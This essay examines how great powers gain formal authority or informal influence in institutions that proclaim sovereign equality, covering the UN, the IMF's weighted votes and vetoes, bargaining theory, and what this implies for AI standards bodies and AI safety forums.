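# Great powers, formal authority and nominal equality in standards bodies and international AI safety forums

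## What it means for states to be equal members of an institution

States set up international institutions to do things they do badly alone, such as lending to governments in a payments crisis, keeping the peace, allocating radio frequencies and setting the dimensions of shipping containers. The members of these institutions differ enormously in wealth, population, armed force and technical skill, yet the founding texts nearly always describe them as equals. Scholars of international relations have long asked how much of this difference persists inside the institution. The question now applies to artificial intelligence (AI) as well, because technical organisations have begun to write AI standards and governments have created a series of new forums since 2023 to discuss AI's risks.

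Two rules within the UN system show how differently institutions can distribute votes among their members. In the General Assembly, each state has one vote. When the Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, gives some members more votes than others. Under the rule in the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement* (2025), an amendment to its charter needs the consent of three-fifths of the members, together holding 85 percent of the total vote. The United States holds 16.49 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International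 Monetary Fund* (2025), so it can block an amendment alone, while Paraguay, also a member, cannot.

Do powerful states hold formal authority inside institutions that call their members equal, or do they mostly prevail by other means? Do the organisations that write AI standards, and the forums where governments discuss AI safety, resemble the older institutions in this respect? Answering either question requires clear definitions of "equal" and "authority", because people use both words loosely.

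### Three meanings of equality

Sovereign equality is the legal principle that every state has the same standing, whatever its size or strength. Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members". In *Sovereign Equality*, Koskenniemi and Kari (2020) trace the idea to eighteenth-century jurists, above all Emer de Vattel. In 1758 Vattel compared nations to free persons and argued that a small republic is as much a sovereign state as the most powerful kingdom, just as a dwarf is as much a man as a giant. The reasoning is close to a tautology, because if being sovereign means having no superior, all sovereigns are equal in that respect.

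That argument is about status and implies very little about who gets their way. Vattel's near-contemporaries recognized this. When the abbé Grégoire proposed a declaration to the French revolutionary Convention to abolish all rank among the representatives of peoples, the German jurist Georg Friedrich von Martens considered it pure natural law and quite useless. Koskenniemi and Kari summarize his view as being that San Marino's envoy would never be the equal of the ambassador of France.

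Viola, Snidal and Zürn (2015), in *Sovereign (In)equality in the Evolution of the International System*, identify three components of sovereign equality. Functional equality means that each state governs itself and none may command another. Legal equality means that courts and rules treat like cases alike. Political equality concerns representation and votes. They distinguish all three from equality of resources, which no one supposes exists. A slightly different division is more useful for studying particular institutions: equal standing in law, equal votes and equal effect on outcomes.

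Under the UN Charter, members have equal standing, meaning that each is a state like the others, can assert its rights and must keep its obligations. Some institutions also give their members equal votes. In the General Assembly, each state has one vote. At the IMF and the World Bank, each state has a seat and a voice, but its voting power varies with economic size. Viola and colleagues describe this as political equality reduced to a place at the table. A state that accepts unequal voting power keeps its sovereign equality in the legal sense, because it consented to the treaty that established the arrangement.

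Equality could also mean having an equal effect on outcomes, but no institution offers that. Even a rule that applies to every member in the same way can be harder on some. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, for example, a member that owes two full years of contributions loses its vote. At the meeting that appointed the AI panel, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Togo had paid enough of their arrears to avoid this. The rule applies regardless of a member's size, though a state with a small treasury may find it harder to keep up.

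Governments have argued over the phrase "sovereign equality" because it covers so much. The United Nations Charter already contained the principle when a 1970 UN declaration on friendly relations among states listed it again. Koskenniemi and Kari explain that the newly independent countries wanted it to mean more than it had. Western delegates spoke of "juridical equality". The developing countries tried, without success, to add a right of states to dispose freely of their natural wealth, because they saw little point in restating an equality that left the distribution of resources unchanged.

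The same ambiguity appeared in the debate on the AI panel. According to AP (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the panel would let all states engage "on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity. The American delegate objected "with sovereignty in mind" and said that her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies. Guterres was concerned with states that lack the expertise to take part, while she was concerned with states that do not want to be told what to do. Both can sincerely appeal to sovereign equality, but an institution that satisfies one of them may well disappoint the other.

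### Authority, influence and hierarchy

Formal authority is a member's right under an institution's written rules to decide, block, appoint or admit. Informal influence is getting one's way by means the rules do not provide, such as paying for a programme, knowing more than the other delegations, applying pressure or making a deal on an unrelated matter. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) makes this distinction for the United States. The United States can veto amendments to some of the institutions' charters, and several studies suggest that it also has "considerable informal influence", since its allies tend to obtain more favourable programmes than other borrowers do.

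Formal authority and informal influence are easy to confuse in practice, because a powerful state usually has both. When a powerful state gets its way, one way to tell them apart is to ask whether a small member would have got the same outcome by taking the same step under the same rule. If so, power made no difference at that step. If the outcome would have differed because the rule itself weights the votes or reserves the right to certain members, the powerful state had formal authority. If the rule gives both members the same right and the results still differ, the difference came from informal influence outside the rules.

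In the Assembly vote on the AI panel the substitution changes nothing, and nature supplied the experiment, since Paraguay did cast the same vote. At the IMF it changes everything. Let Paraguay alone refuse an amendment and the amendment passes; the difference comes from the voting rule. (Small members can also block one, if more than two-fifths of the membership refuse together.)

A body that works by consensus is a harder case. It adopts a proposal without a vote if no member formally objects, so the rules let any member block a proposal. Suppose a large state objects and the proposal fails, while a small state objects to the next one but withdraws its objection after a telephone call between capitals. Both states had the same right to block a proposal, but only the large state was in a position to use it.

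The test has two weaknesses. Small states are seldom seen taking the step, because they expect to fail or to suffer for it if they succeed, so a record of smooth consensus may hide many cases in which they held back. The test also doesn't capture influence over how the rules were first written. Viola and colleagues argue that powerful states grant weak states some protection when they found an institution, and in exchange shape its procedures in their own favour. If that is right, a veto often reflects influence that a state used at the founding and has benefited from ever since.

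Influence that rests on custom is also hard to classify. The Congressional Research Service notes that US citizens have, by custom, held the presidency of the World Bank since its foundation. Under the definitions used here, this is informal influence, although a practice that has lasted eighty years is about as dependable as a written rule.

Such cases call for a third term, hierarchy, which is a lasting ranking in which some members are entitled to decide or block what others may not, or regularly do so in practice. A reserved seat counts as hierarchy, as does an unwritten arrangement that produces the same winners year after year, but a single diplomatic victory does not, however lopsided.

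Scholars disagree about how broadly to define hierarchy. *The variety of institutionalised inequalities* (2019) criticises a common definition that limits hierarchy to relations of authority, arguing that inequality takes other forms too. Its evidence comes from the League of Nations and other interwar bodies, whose members ranked states by one criterion for voting rights and another for budget shares. The broader definition is more useful here, as long as it is clear each time whether a rule or a practice sustains the ranking.

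Institutions as well as members can have authority. Viola and colleagues adopt a definition under which an institution has authority when states recognise its ability to make binding decisions on matters within their jurisdiction, even against their own preferences. The value of a member's rights depends heavily on the institution's authority. A veto is worth much more in a body that can impose sanctions than in one that only issues recommendations. A powerful state may let every member have an equal vote in the second kind of body because being outvoted there does it little harm.

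### Five questions to put to any institution

Member states can be strictly equal in one aspect of an institution and very unequal in another. Five questions cover most of these aspects.

1. Who is admitted? Equality among members is no help to those outside. Taiwan has an economy similar in size to Poland's, according to the Congressional Research Service, and no seat at the IMF. Some groups of states admit newcomers only by invitation, so that the inequality lies almost wholly at the door and the discussion within can be quite egalitarian.

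2. How do votes count? Members may have one vote each, or votes in proportion to contributions or economic size. It also matters how often anyone votes. Viola and colleagues cite a count in which about two-thirds of the international organisations with at least one great power in them have some provision for majority rule, but they add that delegates rarely invoke voting rules and mostly settle matters through informal understandings.

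3. Who can block? A veto is the power of one member to stop a decision that the others support. A charter may grant it by name, or it may arise from arithmetic, when one member's votes exceed the gap between the required majority and the whole. Under consensus every member has it. To know who can block is often to know more than the distribution of votes reveals, since a state that can never carry a proposal may still be able to kill any it dislikes.

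4. Who controls the agenda and the staff? Somebody decides which proposals reach the table, who drafts the text, who chairs and how long the comment period lasts. These tasks go to those with people to spare. Viola and colleagues list the advantages of powerful states here: more personnel to send to meetings, a more central place in diplomatic networks from which to build coalitions, and more unrelated issues to trade against the one at hand.

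5. Who is hurt when a member leaves? The right to withdraw is usually the same for all, and the consequences are not. If a small member goes, the institution may scarcely notice, while the small member loses its access to loans, markets or information. If the largest contributor goes, the institution may lose its purpose. What a state can obtain by staying out or leaving is its outside option, and a good one makes even an unspoken threat of departure persuasive.

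Admission, votes and blocking rights can mostly be determined by reading the rules. Determining who controls the agenda and the staff requires observing who does the work. The losses a state's departure would cause are not set out in any statute, and they may be the hardest of the five to measure, because when a threat to leave succeeds, the state stays and there is no departure to study.

### Standards bodies and AI safety forums

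A standards body writes voluntary technical specifications, such as how strong a helmet must be, how two telephones exchange data, or how a company should document the risks of a product. The three international bodies that matter most for AI are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The members of ISO and the IEC are national standards organisations, some of them private associations, so sovereign equality applies to them only by analogy. The ITU is a UN agency, and states belong to it directly.

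Committees that write voluntary standards can hold power because a standard can become hard to avoid without being compulsory in itself. A legislature may refer to it in a statute, a buyer may demand it in a contract, or an insurer may ask for it before giving cover.

Trade law gives governments a further reason to follow international standards. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade distinguishes voluntary standards from technical regulations, which governments make mandatory. Article 2.4 requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows an international standard and pursues one of the aims named in the agreement, such as safety, is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade,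 though another member can try to rebut this.

Once a committee adopts a specification, a government that wants to regulate the same product can copy it and be fairly safe from complaint, or depart from it and risk having to defend the departure before a trade panel. The country whose engineers drafted the specification probably has little to change at home. A country that sent nobody to the committee now has the text as the starting point for its own law, even though it is still formally an equal sovereign state.

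AI safety forums have no such machinery. The term covers standing or recurring meetings of governments on the risks of advanced AI, such as the summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The forums are closely tied to testing institutes, which are government offices that evaluate advanced AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The summits have no weighted votes and produce declarations that each government may sign or not. Any hierarchy among the governments would have to be found in who is invited, in the expertise of the testers and in the access that a few governments have to the companies that build the models.

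## Why powerful states get more than an equal share

Some members of an institution may consistently outrank others even when it has no weighted votes or reserved seats, and theorists of international relations disagree about the source of that rank. The source matters in practice because rank based on wealth and armed force should fade as these do, while rank granted by a charter may last for decades after a state has lost the strength that earned it.

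### Capability or accepted authority

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argues that because no world government can command states, each has to look after itself. They therefore all do much the same things, such as taxing, policing and defending a territory. Viola (2013), in *Stratificatory differentiation as a constitutive principle of the international system*, explains that Waltz treats states as like units because of this duplication. If states differ neither in formal standing nor in function, they can be ranked only by capabilities such as population, wealth and arms. On this account, a great power's dominance within an institution comes from capabilities it has outside that institution.

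Some changes in world politics look much as Waltz would expect. From the 1970s to the 1990s the Group of Seven (G-7), a club of rich countries in which the United States had most control over the agenda, guided the IMF and set the limits of trade talks. Stone's *Controlling Institutions* describes how the larger Group of Twenty (G-20) took over many of the G-7's roles as China, India and Brazil gained weight in the world economy. This shift required no treaty amendment. Ranks written into treaties are harder for Waltz to explain, because they tend to stay the same when the distribution of power changes.

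Lake (2009) raises a different objection in *Regional hierarchy*, accepting that the international system has no ruler but denying that this determines how any two states within it relate to each other. That inference is a fallacy of division, which assumes that whatever is true of a whole is true of its parts. For example, a town without a mayor can still have employers with authority over their employees.

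A follower of Waltz can answer that a right to command must come from somewhere. Lake's own example is Arnold Schwarzenegger, who went from actor to governor of California because the state's constitution gave the winner of an election the powers of the office. No law above states gives a great power such a right. Lake replies that authority can also come from an exchange. A dominant state provides weaker ones with order: protection from attack, some security of property, and confidence that others will keep their promises. In return, the weaker states accept that it may issue certain commands and that they ought to comply. If both sides regard the commands as rightful, the dominant state has authority even though no charter mentions it.

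Such authority varies in degree. A weaker state may accept an order not to ally with the leader's rival but feel free to ignore an order to join the leader's war. The more kinds of action the leader can rightfully regulate, the steeper the hierarchy, with full independence at one end of the scale and empire near the other. Under the definitions used here, practice sustains this hierarchy, and none of it is formal authority.

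If the exchange is real, it should affect how both parties behave, and Lake reports four such effects. Subordinate states spend less of their national income on defence. They are more open to trade, particularly with other subordinates of the same dominant state. The dominant state is more likely to come to their aid in a crisis, and they are more likely to follow it into war. Nearly all the Latin American states followed the United States into both world wars, although many states that follow a dominant state into war contribute no resources.

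These patterns are good evidence that rank has effects, but weaker evidence that anyone thinks the rank rightful. Lake measures American hierarchy by indicators such as military bases, exchange-rate links and trade dependence, and a government may host a base and spend less on its army simply because that saves money, or because refusing would be dangerous. The declarations of war are stronger evidence that states accept the hierarchy as legitimate. A government that declares war but sends no troops adds nothing on the battlefield, so its declaration looks like a public acknowledgement of a leader, though fear of the leader's displeasure could also explain it. Waltz's and Lake's theories are probably easiest to tell apart when the leader asks for something outside the bargain. Lake's theory implies that clients will refuse and think themselves entitled to, while on Waltz's view their answer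 depends only on the consequences of refusing.

### Rank written into law

Waltz and Lake look for rank outside the legal texts, but the international lawyer Gerry Simpson finds it within them. Simpson (2004), in *Great powers and outlaw states*, traces how a legal order formally based on sovereign equality has accommodated the great powers since the early nineteenth century. He calls the result "legalised hegemony". As he restates the definition in *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux*, a small elite of strong states holds constitutional privileges and duties that other states lack. The lesser states recognise the elite's superiority as a political fact and accept that the privileges follow from it. Within the elite, states treat one another as rough equals.

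The argument for such an arrangement is that it is necessary. A legal order cannot succeed against the will of the strongest states, and they will not support one that gives them no more say than other states, so the law has to give them more. Simpson finds this reasoning, often quite explicit, in the work of the Dutch jurist Pieter Kooijmans, who wrote a treatise on the legal equality of states in 1964 but accepted that some inequalities need legal recognition.

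Throughout the negotiations over the League of Nations Covenant in 1919, delegates talked of "great powers", while Paul Hymans of Belgium defended the smaller states. *The variety of institutionalised inequalities* records that the final draft replaced the phrase with "Principal Allied and Associated Powers". The drafters thus gave particular states a rank without naming the quality that entitled them to it.

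Viola argues that a single document can proclaim equality and grant privileges without contradiction, because the principle of treating like cases alike doesn't determine the content of the rules. Being alike in one respect doesn't determine who should get what. She borrows an example from the philosopher J. R. Lucas, in which someone reasons that all men are men, so they are equally men, and therefore equal. The same reasoning would make all numbers equal.

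Somebody even has to decide which countries qualify for equal membership. India joined the League of Nations while still a colony, and its population of 300 million was a main argument for admitting it. The negotiators thought that Newfoundland, a British dominion, was too small for the same representation, and they left it off the list of original members.

Viola also argues that expansion gives an institution's old core a reason to create a new rank inside it, because admitting many members with different interests makes agreement harder and the core's agenda more difficult to advance. Her examples are the Congress of Vienna in 1814–15, where the great powers reserved management of the system to themselves just as it expanded, the Security Council within a nearly universal United Nations, and the G-7 and G-20. She concedes that these are anecdotes and that she has no systematic evidence.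 The UN case also fits her argument less well, since the founders created the permanent seats in 1945, before most of today's members had joined. Her argument can still account for this if the founders expected the growth, but then their expectation explains more than the growth itself.

The obvious defence of these ranks is that members consented to them. Viola replies that many unequal procedures lack consent and meet with protest, but members did sign the treaties that set up the ranks in the Charter and the IMF's Articles. How strongly their consent supports the ranks depends on what they would have had if they had refused.

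### Exceptions for the state that can walk away

Randall Stone, an American political scientist, bases his theory on states' alternatives to cooperating. *Informal governance in international organizations* (Stone, 2013) discusses structural power alongside formal authority and informal influence. A state has structural power if its alternatives are attractive and taking them would hurt the others. It does best if it never has to use this power openly.

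The argument is that a state with good alternatives cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that would damage it badly, because everyone knows it could leave. A weaker state can make that promise, since leaving would hurt it more than obeying. Because the organisation is worth less to all its members without the leading state, they accept an exchange, usually without saying so. The leading state takes temporary control when it has a lot at stake, and in ordinary times the weaker states have a larger share of formal control than their strength would earn them.

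If intervening had no drawbacks for the leading state, it would do so constantly, and the other members would have little reason to stay. If the drawbacks, mostly bad publicity, were too great, the leading state might lose interest. Stone infers that an organisation's design shows how its members balanced these risks. Judges have to justify their decisions by legal reasoning, so a government that pressures them is visibly acting improperly. Staff with wide executive discretion are much easier to approach quietly. Assemblies of states lie between the two, because they deliberate in the open but someone can fix the agenda beforehand. Stone also expects more informality where power is more unequal and where the leader's interests change more abruptly, and he observes that the European Union (EU) runs its security policy less formally than its trade policy.

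Some scholars doubt that informal practice serves powerful states. Kleine, writing about EU legislation in the journal issue that Stone introduces, argues that governments depart from the treaties' voting rules to accommodate one another's political difficulties at home, while deterring requests for special treatment that lack a good reason. If so, a small country could benefit as easily as a large one. Stone partly answers this by arguing that several major members share and negotiate informal control in an organisation with no single dominant member. This implies that Stone's theory fits best where one state dominates.

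Peterson (2022), in *Understanding Intergovernmental Organizations and their Member States as Co-Participants*, objects that power-centred theories, including Stone's, lump weaker members together as "agenda-takers" with hardly any choice. Peterson instead treats authority as a relationship that followers keep reassessing. Before complying, a government asks whether an instruction serves the goal it shares with the others or mainly benefits whoever issued it. Afterwards, it asks whether compliance brought that goal any closer. Stone's model allows for this, because weak members must prefer the whole package to leaving, but it includes little about how those members differ from one another.

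The theory also becomes circular if an observer calls a case exceptional because the leading state took control of it, since no case could then disprove it. Stone avoids this in his work on the IMF by specifying beforehand which borrowers should attract American intervention and then checking the Fund's records.

### Equal vetoes, unequal shares

Functionalists explain institutions by their common benefits, much as one might explain traffic lights by the accidents they prevent. Stone remarks that somebody still has to decide which stream of traffic gets priority. Stephen Krasner made a similar argument about communications in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). Governments generally agreed that they needed common rules for radio frequencies, because signals interfere with one another, but they disagreed about which rules to adopt. Under several of the possible arrangements,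 nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Krasner argued that powerful states shaped the choice among these arrangements by influencing who took part, what procedure the parties followed and how attractive the alternatives were.

Simple arithmetic shows how an alternative turns into a larger share. Suppose that states A and B can make an arrangement worth 100 in total, and that each can veto it. Without an agreement A gets 40 and B gets 10. Neither will accept less than it already has, so they are really bargaining over the remaining 50. If they divide that equally, each gains 25, and A ends with 65 and B with 35. In general, A's share is 50 plus half the difference between the two fallbacks:

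A's share = 50 + (40 − 10) / 2 = 65

A and B have identical vetoes, nobody has broken a rule, and A may not even have mentioned that it could do without the deal. B's veto still helps it. If A could impose any terms that B slightly preferred to leaving, A could keep almost 90 and give B little more than 10. B therefore gains about 25 from its veto, but remains 15 short of an equal share.

This result assumes, first, that the parties are equally patient and skilful, since otherwise they might not split the surplus equally, and second, that A keeps receiving its 40 while the talks continue. If A could get 40 only by quitting for good, but would get 50 by continuing to bargain, its threat to quit would be a bluff, and B could hold out for an even split. Large states often meet the second assumption because they continue to benefit from their home market, army or currency during negotiations.

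Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) describes a harsher situation in which strong states can change the fallback of weak ones, which he calls "go-it-alone power". Suppose A and B each have 38 before anyone proposes a common arrangement. If A goes ahead with other partners, A rises to 40 and B drops to 10 because B's trade moves elsewhere. The bargain again gives B 35. B signs freely because 35 is much better than 10, but it ends up worse off than before the proposal. Gruber's cases include the North American Free Trade Agreement, which he thinks Mexico joined partly because the United States and Canada had already made a trade agreement without it.

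Gruber's mechanism is difficult to verify because an observer has to establish that a government would have preferred the old situation, and governments that have just signed a treaty seldom admit this. Evidence that weaker states weigh their alternatives is easier to find. Stone cites research by Obydenkova and Libman on the Commonwealth of Independent States, an organisation of former Soviet republics. Its members sign some agreements and decline others, judging each time how far to appease Russia without becoming entangled. Their decisions depend on what alternatives they have.

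Daniel Drezner argues in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that a state's outside option in regulation comes from the size of its domestic market. Foreign firms adapt to the rules of a market they cannot do without, so its government can get much of what it wants without any international agreement. Common rules spread if the governments of the largest markets agree among themselves, but rival standards are likely if they disagree, whatever an international organisation may recommend. Peterson draws on Drezner for the point that strong states in agreement can impose rules on others through their own national law, but adds that when they need the active help of other governments, they have reason to work through an organisation, where they can offer those governments some assurance against exploitation.

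### What protects weaker members

In *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans ask why a weak state would join an organisation that strong ones designed. They argue that the founders needed willing members and offered them such assurances in the form of legal safeguards. A right of veto gives a weak state leverage to seek concessions. An exit clause lets it leave lawfully, which makes a threat to leave more believable.

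A member that can block a decision has less need to escape it, so veto rights and exit clauses should be substitutes. A comparison of founding treaties supports this. Exit clauses appear in 41 percent of the treaties that require unanimity, 57 percent of those that provide for majority decisions with one vote per state, and 77 percent of those with weighted votes. Daßler and colleagues also find safeguards more often where the founders were more unequal in power. They quote an adviser to the US State Department on the weighted votes planned for the IMF in 1944. He wrote that the larger nations knew the small ones could withdraw, and that this "acts as a brake" on any wish by the larger nations to use their votes without restraint.

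The strength of the brake depends on how well the small nation would do after withdrawing. An exit clause does not improve its position outside, but it can make leaving less damaging. Suppose that without a clause B would lose 8 in penalties and goodwill by leaving, so that its fallback drops from 10 to 2, while A is too strong for anyone to penalise. B's share then falls from 35 to 31, and an exit clause restores the missing 4. If the penalty hit both states equally, the difference between their fallbacks would stay at 30 and the clause would not change their shares. The clause therefore helps weak states to the extent that leaving without it would hurt them more than it would hurt strong ones. Opt-outs, which let a member stay while declining a particular obligation, presumably work in the same way and are worth most to a state that could not simply ignore the obligation.

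Safeguards such as vetoes and exit clauses protect every member, including the strongest, and they become more attractive to a strong state as it declines. Daßler and colleagues argue that Western powers, which now find it harder to assemble majorities, use vetoes and exit clauses to extract concessions from the organisations they created or to sabotage them. They suggest giving both declining and rising powers special vetoes or staff positions, and attaching extra penalties to withdrawal by a powerful member. The first suggestion would be another case of what Simpson calls legalised hegemony. The second faces the commitment problem Stone describes, because a state strong enough to leave can often ignore the penalty.

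### What the accounts imply for voluntary texts

Much of the evidence above comes from war, lending and trade, where decisions have immediate force. Members have less at stake in a body that issues only voluntary texts, and the theories make different predictions about such a body.

If Waltz is right, powerful states will readily concede equal votes in standards bodies and AI safety forums, then follow the texts that suit them and neglect the others. Influence should closely track capability with little delay, so a rising state should gain influence in committees before the formal rules change. If a country remained dominant there long after its industry had declined, that would be evidence against this view.

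Under Lake's theory, a leader's clients should tend to support its proposals even on matters in which they have no stake of their own, as the Latin American states did when they declared war. If close allies regularly split over technical questions and the leader lets them, its authority does not extend to those questions.

Simpson's and Viola's work implies that rank among states will eventually take a legal form. If Viola is right, this should happen roughly as membership widens, with the core states setting up permanent seats, steering groups or smaller invitation-only meetings. A voluntary body that admitted everyone and developed no inner tier over several decades would be evidence against her argument.

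On Stone's theory, the written procedure should govern most business, and leading states should rarely intervene, because few voluntary texts affect something they care about intensely. When a text does, for example because it would shut a major national industry out of foreign markets, he would expect the state to apply pressure where the rules leave discretion, such as over what to work on and who drafts it. Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe, who study standards bodies, give more weight to how well a country organises its experts, which would make influence in drafting routine.

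Any member may ignore a voluntary text, but a state with a large market can then write its own rule and expect foreign firms to comply, while a small state may have to accept someone else's rule. The bargaining model therefore implies that the final wording should be closer to what states with large markets want than a count of votes would suggest. If two of those states want incompatible things, there may be no common text.

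Legal safeguards should matter less here, at least at first. Members can ignore a text without having negotiated an opt-out, so weaker members can tolerate majority voting without demanding a veto. This freedom protects them less once legislatures, large buyers and trade panels start to rely on the text, and by then the vote may be over.

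## Votes weighted by money: the IMF and the World Bank

The IMF lends mostly money that its members have contributed, and it ties their votes to those contributions. Each member's formal rank is therefore a public number, which researchers can compare with what the member actually obtains.

### How to compute a member's votes

Each member pays the IMF a subscription called its quota, measured in special drawing rights (SDRs), the Fund's own unit of account. The SDR's value follows a basket of major currencies, and in December 2024 one SDR was worth 1.30 US dollars. According to a summary of the rules in Beijing Review (2010), a member pays up to a quarter of its quota in SDRs or widely accepted currencies and the rest in its own currency. The quota also affects how much the member can borrow.

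Every member has the same number of basic votes, plus one vote for each SDR 100,000 of quota:

votes = basic votes + (quota in SDR / 100,000)

Basic votes make up 5.502 percent of all votes, according to the quota tables in IMF (2010). The total is about 5.04 million votes, so each of the 191 members gets 1,452 basic votes. Ethiopia's quota of SDR 300.7 million adds 3,007, so it should have 4,459 votes in all. *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (Yaregal, 2026) reports the same number.

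The voting table in the annual report of the IMF (2025) gives these figures for 30 April 2025:

| Member | Votes | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 831,394 | 16.49% |
| Japan | 309,657 | 6.14% |
| China | 306,281 | 6.08% |
| Paraguay | 3,466 | 0.07% |
| Tuvalu | 1,477 | 0.03% |

Almost all of Tuvalu's votes are basic votes. On quota alone the United States would outvote it by about 33,000 to 1, but basic votes reduce the ratio to 563 to 1. Each member used to have a flat 250 basic votes, so every rise in quotas diluted them. The G-24, a group of developing countries that coordinates positions on monetary questions, has long objected to this dilution, and its paper *The Governance* (2024) attributes the skewed distribution of votes partly to it. In 2008 the members agreed to an amendment that fixed basic votes as a percentage of total votes. Under the old rule they would now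 make up just under 1 percent of the total.

The quotas themselves follow a formula only loosely. The current one, also from 2008, combines four measures, each expressed as the member's share of the world total. The IMF weights them as follows:

calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

GDP is a blend of output at market exchange rates (60 percent) and output adjusted for price differences between countries (40 percent). Openness is the volume of a country's payments to and receipts from the rest of the world. Variability is how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate, and reserves are its official holdings of gold and foreign currency. The exponent, called a compression factor, narrows the gaps between members. If one member's weighted total is 1,000 times another's, its result is only about 700 times as large. The Fund then rescales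 the results to add up to 100 percent.

The formula produces a single number for two poorly matched purposes. GDP and reserves indicate how much a country can lend, while variability indicates how badly it may need to borrow. Governments then negotiate the actual quotas, and no member's quota can change without its consent. This helps explain why China still has slightly fewer votes than Japan, whose economy is less than a quarter the size of China's.

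### Who can block a decision

According to the Congressional Research Service, IMF loans and most other business need only a simple majority of the votes, while major decisions need 70 or 85 percent. Changes to quotas and amendments to the charter both need 85 percent. The other 190 members together have only 83.51 percent, so the United States can block either.

Any group of countries with more than 15 percent of the votes has the same veto. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, the original BRICS countries, together have 14.15 percent, just short of that threshold. Indonesia, which joined the group in 2025, would take them to 15.1 percent. They would still have to agree each time they used the veto, while the United States can use its veto alone.

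The United States cannot block a loan by itself. The Executive Board, which approves loans, has 25 directors. The largest members each have their own director, and the rest share one with other countries. Paraguay shares a director with Argentina, Chile and three other neighbours. That director must cast the group's votes as a block, so Paraguay's votes may support a decision that Paraguay opposes. The nine directors for the G-7 countries and the Dutch-Belgian and Nordic-Baltic groups together have 52 percent of the votes, so they can approve a loan that the other sixteen oppose.

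In November 2024 the IMF's Executive Board gained a third director for sub-Saharan Africa, but the change gave the region no additional votes. The three directors represent 45 countries and together have 4.6 percent of the votes, less than Germany has alone.

Members must review quotas at least every five years. The last review to shift shares substantially ended in 2010, but the reform took effect only in January 2016. The sixteenth review ended in December 2023 with a 50 percent increase for every member, which leaves their shares unchanged. Central Banking's *IMF members approve 50% increase in quotas* notes that many countries had demanded a reallocation. Governors with nearly 93 percent of the votes approved the increase, and Shalal reported for Reuters that the decision largely followed a US-backed plan.

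That increase has still not taken effect. It needs the written consent of members with 85 percent of total quotas, as IMF (2025) sets out, and the United States has about 17.4 percent, so the increase cannot take effect without US consent. The deadline has moved several times, and in May 2026 the Executive Board extended it to 15 November 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). US consent requires approval from Congress, which the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was still working to secure in October, as IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* reports.

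The seventeenth review is supposed to deal with the shares. In April 2026 the ministers on the Fund's main steering committee endorsed principles for it (IMF 2026). Under these principles, changes should be gradual, protect the poorest members and avoid "excessive change in any single review". Bessent wants a new formula before any realignment. Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, expect members to regard the review as illegitimate if it leaves the formula and the shares unchanged. They also point to American and Japanese reluctance to enlarge China's role. The rules favour the reluctant side because the United States can veto a realignment, including one that would end its veto by taking it below 15 percent.

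### Why 49 votes can be worth no more than one

Shares of votes are a poor measure of power. Suppose that A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and that a decision needs 51. B and C have only 50 together, so three coalitions can win:

| Winning coalition | Votes | Members whose departure would break it |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | A, C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

A can break all three coalitions, while B and C can break one each. B's 49 votes give it no more power than C's single vote, because each can win only with A. The American lawyer John Banzhaf popularized this method in the 1960s, and researchers have since applied it to the IMF.

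The result depends on the threshold. If a decision needs all 100 votes, any of the three members can block it, so they are equally powerful. A high threshold makes it easier for small members to block a proposal, but harder for anyone to pass one. Under the 85 percent rule, the United States resembles A in that no coalition can win without it. But A needs only one partner, while the United States needs members with another 68.5 percent of the votes, so it can stop changes much more easily than it can bring them about.

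An episode at the Fund's annual meetings in October 2026 fits this pattern. The United States pressed other members to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in the steering committee's statement, according to The Straits Times' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, ‘advanced intelligence’ risks*. The published text used neither term and referred instead to "advanced intelligence technologies". The Saudi chair said all members had agreed to the wording. The United States apparently had enough influence to keep out the usual term but not to insert its own.

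Banzhaf's count treats every coalition as equally likely, but the G-7 countries side with one another far more often than the United States sides with Iran. A member that nobody expects to change sides has less leverage than the count implies.

The IMF's directors seldom vote. Under the Fund's Rule C-10, the chair ordinarily ascertains "the sense of the meeting in lieu of a formal vote". Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, in *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations*, explain that the sense of the meeting is a position whose supporters have enough votes to carry it if a vote were called. The chair therefore adds up the directors' voting weights without announcing it. A director with 1.4 percent of the votes can speak for as long as one with 16 percent but adds much less to the tally.

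### Who gets the easier loans

The United States cannot veto a loan on its own, so if its friends regularly get better terms, the veto is not the reason. The reason could be an understanding among the nine directors who together hold a majority, or pressure on the staff who negotiate the terms before the Board sees them.

The IMF pays out a loan in instalments and can suspend a programme if the borrower breaks its conditions. Randall Stone's *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (2004) analysed monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000. It found that the Fund enforced its conditions less strictly on countries that received more American aid, belonged to postcolonial organisations such as the French-speaking bloc, or voted like their patrons at the UN.

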